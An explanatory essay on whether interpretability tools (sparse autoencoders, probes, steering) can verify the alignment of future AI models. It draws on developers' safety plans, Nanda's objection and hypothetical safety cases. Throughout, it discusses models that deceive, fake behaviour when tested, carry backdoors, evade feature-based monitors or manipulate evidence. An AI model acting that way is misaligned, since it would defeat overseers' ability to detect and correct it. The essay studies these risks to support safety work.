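# Objections to relying on interpretability to verify the alignment of future AI models

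## How researchers look inside a model and what developers plan to use it for

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce more text, and which are used in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers want these models to be aligned, meaning that they have the goals and tendencies their developers intended. A capable model with bad goals might behave well whenever someone is checking, so several developers have proposed examining models' internal workings as well as testing their behaviour. Some have included interpretability in their plans for testing more powerful models, though how far they can rely on it is disputed.

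Interpretability research is necessary because nobody writes a language model's behaviour by hand. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts these models with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets users tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well, but no person designs the steps by which it does so.

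Researchers call a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs a black-box method. A white-box method uses the model's internals.

### From activations to features

Suppose someone asks a model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and the model answers "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text and skipped that step. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the output which one the model used.

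The model converts the words into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the lists and produces new ones for the next layer. The numbers a model computes while processing an input are its activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed, activations change with the input, so a question about Dallas produces different activations from a question about Oslo. Anyone with access to the model can record all of a model's activations exactly, which neuroscientists can't do for the activity of a brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

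The obvious place to start is the single neuron, which here means one position in those lists. According to Amodei, researchers had some success with this between 2014 and 2020 in models that classify images. They found a neuron that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and showed that the car neuron responded to wheel neurons firing in the lower part of the picture. Olah's programme of studying networks this way became known as mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations component by component. When Anthropic's founders turned to language models in 2021, they again found a few neurons they could interpret, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

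Researchers moved from studying individual neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for one concept. A "Texas" feature, for example, would be a combination of many neurons' activations, some raised and others lowered, that appears when Texas is relevant. Geometrically, it is a direction in the space of possible activations.

Each neuron responds to a mix of concepts because of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a model with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions: Texas as (1, 0), jazz as (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about Texas alone produces the activations (1, 0). To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers can multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and add up the products. Texas scores 1 and the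 other two score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. A text about jazz in Texas produces (0.5, 0.87), on which Texas and jazz each score about 0.5 and tax law scores −1. The positive scores are lower but still identify the right concepts. The method fails only when a text is about all three concepts, because the directions cancel to (0, 0) and every concept scores 0. Superposition therefore works well as long as few concepts are active at the same time, and most texts involve very few of the concepts a model has learned. But it makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since a neuron like the first one in this example responds to all three concepts rather than representing one.

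The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Write x for the list of activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction, each f is a number, zero or above, that gives the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a constant offset. The number of directions n is far larger than the number of neurons. Training, in the common version, minimises the sum of two quantities:

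‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher sets λ to decide how much that matters. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They hope that if a dictionary of directions can rebuild activations from a few entries at a time, those entries will correspond to concepts, and they often appear to. For the question about Dallas, a good autoencoder would show a short list of active features, including "Dallas", "capital" and "Texas". The "Texas" feature is interesting because the word does not appear in the question.

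Features don't come with labels, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and judge what those texts have in common. They can also have another AI system do this, which Amodei calls autointerpretability. Some features were surprisingly specific, such as one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

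### Circuits, probes and steering

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from the question to the answer, so researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. In Amodei's account of the Dallas question, a "located within" circuit makes the "Dallas" feature trigger the "Texas" feature, and another circuit makes "Austin" fire once "Texas" and "capital" are both active. This suggests that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step. Other circuits show that a model chooses rhymes ahead of time when it writes verse and uses the same concepts across languages. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by a largely manual process, and he expected a model to contain millions.

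Probes take fewer resources and are much less ambitious. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would collect passages about Texas and passages about other states, record the model's activations on each, and fit a set of weights w and a constant c so that the score w·x + c is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The researcher can then run the probe on the Dallas question. A positive score is evidence that information about Texas is present at that point in the model. It doesn't show that the model uses the information to reach "Austin", which is what a circuit is meant to show. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what a probe should look for and supply labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought of. But they can build a probe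 for deception without explaining the rest of the model, as long as they have examples of deception that resemble the cases that matter.

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction to see how its behaviour changes. In the simplest form, a researcher replaces x with x + αd, where d is the direction of a feature and α sets the size of the change. Anthropic's best-known demonstration was "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Researchers also use steering to test proposed circuits. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas", then swapping the Texas features for those of California should produce "Sacramento". Anthropic's interpretability team reported that result in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in March 2025. It is better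 evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is text produced on the way to an answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Developers check this text for signs of bad intentions, often with the help of other models. Reading a chain of thought is a black-box method because the text is part of the model's output, and the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. When a model answers "Austin" without writing out any steps, the step through Texas exists only in the activations.

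Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions the test. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two, in which case good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. With white-box methods, a researcher can look for a feature, or train a probe, that indicates whether the model represents its situation as a test. The researcher can then steer against that representation to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

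### The "brain scan" and its two dates

Amodei's essay is the fullest public statement of what a developer hopes to get from interpretability. He worries that training might give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, without anyone having intended either. Behavioural tests are especially weak against deception. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be worth something but no one would rely on it. He also thinks that the opacity of models has stalled the debate about these risks. Without a way to catch a model planning a deception, people are left with theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others find laughable. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger.

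In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for the most advanced models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. It would look for tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and flaws that let users bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and it would identify the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning the model, training it further to fix the problems they found, and scanning again to check whether the training had worked. As early practice, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams, some using interpretability tools, tried to find it.

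Amodei addresses a problem with the medical comparison in a footnote. If developers train a model until its scan comes back clean, they may only teach it to produce clean scans. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers. The usual alignment methods are like the training set. They reward a model for appearing aligned, and a check that had no part in the training can catch a model that learned only the appearance. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on what interpretability tools report. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during a single production run, because each time the results change the training, a little of the test leaks into it.

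This makes interpretability more than a supplement, at least for detecting deception. Amodei expects scans of this kind to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, a tier for future models in the company's safety policy at the time. He says in another footnote that other techniques for reducing risk should be used alongside them. Still, of the plans that developers have published, his comes closest to making interpretability the main check.

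Amodei gives two timelines for interpretability. Anthropic's research goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei doesn't define "reliably" or "most", or name a test that would show whether Anthropic had met the goal. He also says that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability maturing within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035, counting from April 2025) into an "MRI for AI", a diagnostic tool that developers could depend on even for very advanced models. This forecast sets a higher bar than the 2027 goal, which covers only most problems.

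He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the date by which he bets the MRI will be ready. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, in which even partial progress helps. To speed up interpretability, he asks other companies, academics and independent researchers to put more work into the field. He wants governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, but he opposes legally requiring the scans because the practice is too undeveloped for a law to specify. He also argues that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of that time to let interpretability catch up.

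### The job in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans

OpenAI had given interpretability a formal role two years earlier. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to have such systems align much more capable ones. The first step was to develop a training method that would still work when people could no longer judge a model's output unaided. The next was to validate the resulting model through two automated searches on an equal footing, one for problematic behaviour and one, using interpretability, for problematic internals. Finally, they planned to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that their techniques, including interpretability, detected the worst cases.

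OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and moved its remaining members to other teams. The team's end is little evidence of whether the plan was sound, because OpenAI never carried it far enough to find out.

Google DeepMind gives interpretability a smaller role. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI assistance to help people judge work that they couldn't assess alone. The second is to use monitoring and restrictions on access, so that the model has less chance to do harm if training has left it misaligned. The paper lists interpretability among the things that can make both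 defences more effective, along with better estimates of a model's uncertainty and safer system design. Without further progress in interpretability, the plan would be weaker but would still include both defences.

The plans differ partly in what each developer expects to know. Amodei wants to find out whether a model is aligned and correct it if it isn't. The second line of defence in Google DeepMind's approach is useful even when nobody can tell whether a model is aligned.

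### Interpretability in Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a better guide to the company's commitments than an essay by its chief executive. When Anthropic announced the first version in September 2023, it had not yet written the requirements for AI Safety Level 4. It suggested that they might call for kinds of assurance that were still unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. That would have been a demanding use of interpretability, close to a proof of safety.

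The later versions before 2026 instead required an argument, called an "affirmative case", once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates describes this requirement without naming a method, so interpretability could have contributed evidence but wasn't required. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

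Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the new version no longer commits Anthropic to making the affirmative case. The industry recommendations include a similar demand for a "strong argument" about risk.

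The new version also explicitly includes interpretability in the company's own plans. At the threshold for automated research and development, Anthropic says it will systematically assess Claude's alignment by examining how it behaves and what it is inclined to do, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". Red-teaming here means having people or models try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses.

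The clause can be read in two ways. Interpretability may be part of the assessment itself, with red-teaming used to test the audits, or both may be used to test the audits. Under either reading, interpretability is only one part of the process, and Anthropic doesn't define how much of it would be "meaningful". A developer could meet this wording with a large programme of circuit analysis or with a few well-chosen probes. The clause is also not a firm commitment. A note to the table describes the column of company plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, and Williams and Freund interpret the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding targets.

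In the industry column, Anthropic sets a higher standard but says less about how to meet it. It calls for a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or inadvertently, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own. It lists likely supports for this argument, including limits on what models can reach inside a company, monitoring of their behaviour, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say that it must. Anthropic also warns that, by this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

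The wording of the interpretability clause has not changed since then, but the threshold that triggers it has. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed this to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with research automation plausibly causing a substantial part of the doubling. It also added a second route for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, in force since 8 July, also requires the doubling to hold against the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Under both 3.1 and 3.4, the company need only "observe or expect"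 the doubling.

Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026, made ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company states that it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress, not a single model. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Under the policy, however, alignment assessments that draw on mechanistic interpretability are now due, as are Risk Reports on their status and noteworthy findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

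Amodei still considers interpretability important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same month, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it to see what it is actually doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He then proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on the speed of AI systems' self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Interpretability isn't one of the five, but it could well be part of the testing and auditing.

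## What it would take to verify alignment from the inside

Verifying that a model is aligned means establishing, with a confidence chosen beforehand, that it lacks a specified kind of bad goal or tendency in all the situations where people will use it. For example, a developer might want to show that the model never knowingly works against its overseers, and might accept at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. This standard is demanding because the developer has to show that something is absent, and so must be able to rely on an audit that finds nothing.

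Audits can be useful without meeting this standard, and finding some flaws is much easier. An audit might find that a model habitually flatters users, which is useful to know but gives little information about what else is wrong with the model. Anthropic's 2027 goal is to find most flaws, which still isn't verification. If a model has twenty problems and an audit finds nineteen, the remaining one may well be deception, since that is the flaw a model would have a reason to conceal.

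Researchers may also want to demonstrate a flaw that they already suspect. If a coding model keeps leaving security holes in important software, they know which behaviour to explain and roughly which inputs to study. The planted-flaw exercise that Amodei describes was also easier than verification in this respect. Several teams succeeded, but their task was to work out what was wrong with the model, not whether anything was wrong.

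### The argument for relying on internals

The argument's two premises are that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can fake its behaviour, giving the answers an aligned model would give whenever someone is checking, and that faking its internal processing is much harder. People who accept both premises often conclude that the only way to tell whether a model is aligned is to examine its internals.

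The first premise depends on a gap between the inputs that developers test and the inputs that the model meets in use. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers on every test, those tests can't distinguish them. But the models must differ on some other input, because a model whose outputs were harmless on every possible input wouldn't be dangerous. A deceptive model can exploit this gap only if it can tell which kind of input it is facing. Developers can make this harder by editing a model's chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded that it isn't in a test, by questioning many copies that can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies, or by setting up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. A capable enough model might see through all of these, but the premise doesn't hold for a model that can't.

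In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher at Stanford, considers what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model. For now, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial. So he accepts something like the first premise, but for later models. To show how safety work was done at the time, he cites the extreme sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability played no part. The example is weak evidence about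 deception, though, because a sycophantic model does not hide its sycophancy.

One good reason to believe the second premise is that ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs, so it doesn't directly reward disguising activations. However, something that is hard to fake can also be hard to read. A diary may be truthful, but nobody can learn its writer's intentions from it if it is in an undeciphered script. The conclusion follows from the two premises only if researchers can also read the relevant internals well enough to notice if something is wrong.

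Even a reliable search for deception would cover only part of alignment. A model might pursue a harmful goal without planning to deceive anyone, or without representing the goal as harmful. Researchers would correctly find no deceptive thoughts in such a model, but it would still be misaligned.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to accept the argument. In May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he called it an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability does too, even if no model ever tries to hide its thoughts, because of superposition and the errors in the tools for undoing it. He doesn't think these problems are easier to solve than those of behavioural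 testing. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, and would use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences.

Nanda's most important point for verification is that interpretability cannot easily show that a model is free of deception. Finding a deception circuit is evidence of deception, but researchers who find none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule that out. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any is little evidence that a model is aligned.

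One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Nanda agreed that this might help but doubted that it could be done. He also worried that a reconstruction might carry over more than researchers realised, through the exact values of the activations or through features that don't mean quite what researchers think. Many parts that make sense individually might also do something unexpected in combination.

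Another reader argued that a complete inventory is unnecessary. On this view, a fairly capable and nearly aligned model will tend either to help its developers make its successors more aligned or to deceive its developers while preserving its own goals. Interpretability would only have to show whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. That would be much easier, but the argument assumes that these are the only two paths and that the measure of deception will keep working as models change.

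Nanda first presented his objection as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a note conceding that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make a claim that strong. The two still disagree, because Amodei expects interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool and Nanda doubts that human researchers will make it that reliable. Nanda isn't very confident about this, though, and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems might achieve if they took over the research.

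### How much a clean audit shows

The strength of a clean audit result as evidence of alignment depends mostly on the audit's miss rate, the share of misaligned models that it passes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 per cent of models like the one under audit are misaligned, and that the audit has a miss rate of 10 per cent and wrongly flags about 5 per cent of aligned models.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the audit passes 10 of them. The other 900 are aligned, and it passes 855 of those. That makes 865 clean results, of which 10 are wrong, so a model with a clean result still has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misaligned. In general, if p is the chance of misalignment before the audit (the prior), m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

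P(misaligned | clean) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table gives the result for several priors and miss rates, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent.

| Chance of misalignment before the audit | After a clean audit, 50% miss rate | After a clean audit, 10% miss rate | After a clean audit, 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 34% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

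Going from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent is a large improvement, and a developer would be foolish to ignore it. But it is still about twelve times the 0.1 per cent that the developer in the opening example was willing to accept. To reach that level from a 10 per cent prior, the miss rate has to be below about 0.9 per cent, so the audit must catch more than 99 of every 100 misaligned models. Eliminating false alarms would hardly help, since it would only bring the 1.2 per cent down to 1.1. (Nanda's own rough figure for high reliability is a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, which is a similar level of confidence about a somewhat different event.)

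If the miss rate were 95 per cent, the audit would pass misaligned models as often as aligned ones, and a clean result would leave the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent. Nanda's claim that finding nothing tells us little is therefore right if miss rates are high, but too pessimistic if they are around 10 per cent. Researchers can't learn the miss rate from the audit itself, so they have to estimate it in other ways, such as by testing the audit on models with known flaws.

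How much a clean audit shows also depends on how likely misalignment seemed beforehand. If an audit misses 10 per cent of misaligned models, someone who initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the model was misaligned can accept a clean result as close to verification. For someone who started at 50 per cent, the same result still leaves a chance of nearly one in ten. The two could agree on the audit's accuracy and still disagree about whether to release the model.

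### Anthropic's sketches of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage the tests meant to prevent one. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability. All three sketches represent their author's opinion, not company policy. Their evidence is hypothetical, and they describe what developers could argue if their experiments turned out well.

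To make a case for alignment based on interpretability, developers would have to support two claims. The first is that the model can't sabotage their work or undermine their oversight without triggering a monitor built from sparse autoencoder features. The second is that it can't hide its abilities or motives during testing and reveal them once deployed without being caught.

To build the monitor, developers would train autoencoders on every layer of the model, list concepts related to sabotage, and look for matching features. They would treat a feature for deception as a moderate concern, because it may be active in many harmless conversations. They would treat a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan as a high concern, because it should be active so rarely in harmless use that any activation justifies ending the session.

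Steering would provide evidence for the other claim, that the model isn't adjusting its behaviour to the test. Before a test, developers would tell the model either that it was being tested or that it was talking to a real person with nobody monitoring, then steer features related to truth so that it treated the statement as true. They could argue for the claim if the model performed no better and behaved no worse when it seemed to believe that nobody was watching.

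The developers would then have to show that their monitor doesn't miss anything important. They would try the method on three model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw), chosen to represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. In all three, high-concern features would have to be active every time the model misbehaved and inactive in harmless situations. Turning the features off would also have to prevent the misbehaviour, which would show that the features helped cause it. Finally, a red team that knew the method but not the specific features would try to build misaligned models that escaped detection, and in the sketch the developers catch all of these models.

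The author also proposes a way to catch features that the autoencoder never learned. Developers would measure how few training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how many repetitions an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. They could then train the autoencoder on enough of the model's own training data to learn the features that a backdoor would involve. Accidental misalignment should take more examples than a designed backdoor, so the autoencoder should learn its features too. This is a serious attempt to show that misalignment is absent, but the author concedes that the measurements might not be usable or that the method might need an unreasonable amount of data.

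A feature for harmful plans may be active when a model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and developers may struggle to tell this apart from a harmful plan of the model's own. Steering may also produce activations so unusual that the model detects something odd or behaves differently because of them. The author doesn't think any of the three sketches fully succeeds.

Even if the interpretability sketch did succeed, it wouldn't quite verify alignment. The author writes the risk as a product:

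P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

Verification is an attempt to show that the first factor is tiny. The sketch that relies on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned, is meant to limit the second. The monitor in the interpretability sketch also mostly limits the second factor, since its purpose is to catch a misaligned model before it does serious harm. The author would prefer to show directly that a model isn't malign, but knows of no promising general strategy for doing so.

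No developer appears to have published a case that meets the standard of the 2024 sketch. The closest is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic produced as practice for possible future obligations. The report covers the models that the company had deployed as of summer 2025, and rates the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". That rating depends on the models' capabilities and safeguards as well as their alignment, because a misaligned model can pose little risk if it is weak or well guarded.

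According to the summary of Bowman's (2025) talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the safety case took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that even these models could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so developers couldn't simply argue that the models were too weak to be dangerous. He also found that working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a reason to expect the 2024 sketch to be harder to carry out than it looks.

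### Acting on a finding

In the leading comment on Nanda's argument, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, mostly agreed with Nanda. But he added that a developer who finds a deceptive model may also need to convince other people that it is deceptive, or to use it safely despite knowing that it is. He was somewhat sceptical that evidence from the model's internals could convince people, and he didn't see how interpretability would help much with safe use.

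Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a case in which a well-tested internal method indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people who examine the action can't see the harm even after someone explains it. The post suggests that they probably wouldn't then withdraw a valuable model or make some other large sacrifice. If this is right, interpretability is unlikely to supply Amodei's "smoking gun" unless it also leads to behaviour that people can recognise as bad.

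The invented numbers above give decision-makers a further reason to hesitate. With a 10 per cent prior, a 10 per cent miss rate and 5 per cent false alarms, an audit of 1,000 models flags 90 misaligned models and 45 aligned ones, so a flagged model has a two-in-three chance of being misaligned. That is alarming, but an executive who wanted to keep the model in use could fairly point out that it might be fine.

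Some replies to Shlegeris were more hopeful. One reader imagined a model whose activations showed complex bioengineering concepts while it was writing a cake recipe, which many people would find suspicious without knowing much about interpretability. In the related discussion of Redwood's argument, others expected researchers to use internal findings to find inputs that would make a model misbehave, and then show people the misbehaviour. This is the best answer to the objection. Redwood Research also suggests it, but warns that researchers who search hard enough for such inputs might make any model look misaligned. The answer doesn't cover a model whose harmful actions are too subtle for people to understand, which is one of the cases where evidence from internals would be most valuable.

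A finding can still be useful if it convinces only a few people. Staff who believe it can tighten the safeguards around the model, and researchers can use the detector to study which training methods remove the problem. The second use conflicts with Amodei's warning against training on the output of interpretability tools. Nanda argued only about detection and left open how to fix a problem once it is found.

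Redwood Research also suggests that developers could commit in advance, perhaps by binding contract, to act if a detector gives a certain result. People would then have to agree on what counts as sufficient evidence before they knew which model the commitment would affect. The 2024 sketch included such a rule. If high-concern features were active more than a handful of times in use, the hypothetical developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. If they caught the model attempting an extremely harmful plan, they would also stop using closely related models and make the information public.

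## How much of a model the explanations leave out

An audit can't find a flaw in a part of the model that its tools don't cover. Nanda's question about whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model is therefore very important, but answering it requires a way to measure the percentage. Researchers measure the completeness of their explanations in several ways, and a tool can score well on one measure and badly on another.

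### Features found and features missed

The simplest measure is the number of features researchers have found, divided by an estimate of how many the model contains. Amodei's figures, 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and a billion or more concepts in even a small model, give 3 per cent at most. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also used 30 million features, spread across all the layers of Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

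The 3 per cent is only a rough guess, because both numbers behind it are uncertain. Amodei doesn't explain where the billion comes from, and the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. It isn't clear whether the larger dictionary covers more of the model or describes the same part in finer detail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers including Nanda, concedes that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Without one, nobody can say how many features a model has.

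Suppose it is right anyway, and that a flaw involves 20 features, each of which researchers had an independent 3 per cent chance of finding. The chance that they missed all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, so even with such low coverage there is a 46 per cent chance that they found at least one. The chance that they found at least two is only 12 per cent, and the chance of at least three is 2 per cent. The table extends the example to higher coverage.

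| Share of all features found | Chance of finding at least 1 of the 20 | Chance of finding at least 10 | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 14% | 95% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 59% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The coverage researchers need depends on how many of the 20 features they must find to detect the flaw. If any one feature is enough, covering 14 per cent of the model gives them a 95 per cent chance of success. If all 20 are needed, researchers must cover about 99.7 per cent of the model to have the same chance.

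The assumption of independence is doubtful, because features that belong to one flaw are likely to be active in the same situations. If researchers train the dictionary on texts that include none of those situations, they will miss all 20 features. Sharkey and colleagues describe a mild case, in which dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-format text had them. In the extreme case, where researchers find either all 20 features or none, the chance of finding any falls from 46 per cent to 3 per cent. The chance would probably be lower still for a backdoor that is active on one input in a million, because the training text would contain few examples of its features.

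Some flaws should be easier to find than the example suggests, because they appear in far more conversations and so give a dictionary more chances to learn them. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model organism trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They were surprised to find that the features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

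Even then, researchers who find one feature might not recognise the flaw. Suppose the feature they find is active on texts about keeping secrets. It is one of 30 million, and it is also active on detective stories and plans for surprise parties. Nothing about it shows that the model uses it when deciding what to tell its developers. To learn that, researchers would need to see the features it connects to, which in this example they haven't found. An accurate label doesn't establish what a feature does in a particular answer either. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example is active on texts about Texan law and government, although the answer had nothing to do with law.

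### Putting the rebuilt activations back

Counting features treats them all as equally important. Researchers can avoid this by checking how well their features rebuild the model's activations. With x and x̂ standing for the original and rebuilt activations, as before, and x̄ for the average activation, the share of the variation that the autoencoder fails to capture is

(average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

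When a dictionary lacks one feature, it can also misstate the strength of another. In the two-neuron model from earlier, a text about jazz in Texas produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). If a dictionary has learned Texas and tax law but not jazz, its best reconstruction is (0.5, 0), which omits jazz and shows Texas at half strength. The error is (0, 0.87), and its squared length is about three-quarters of the original's.

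Errors in real models follow a pattern, so researchers can't reasonably ignore them as random noise. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a simple linear formula, given only the original activations, predicted much of the error's size and direction. This suggests that the dictionaries systematically miss some kinds of structure, but it is also a clue about how to improve them.

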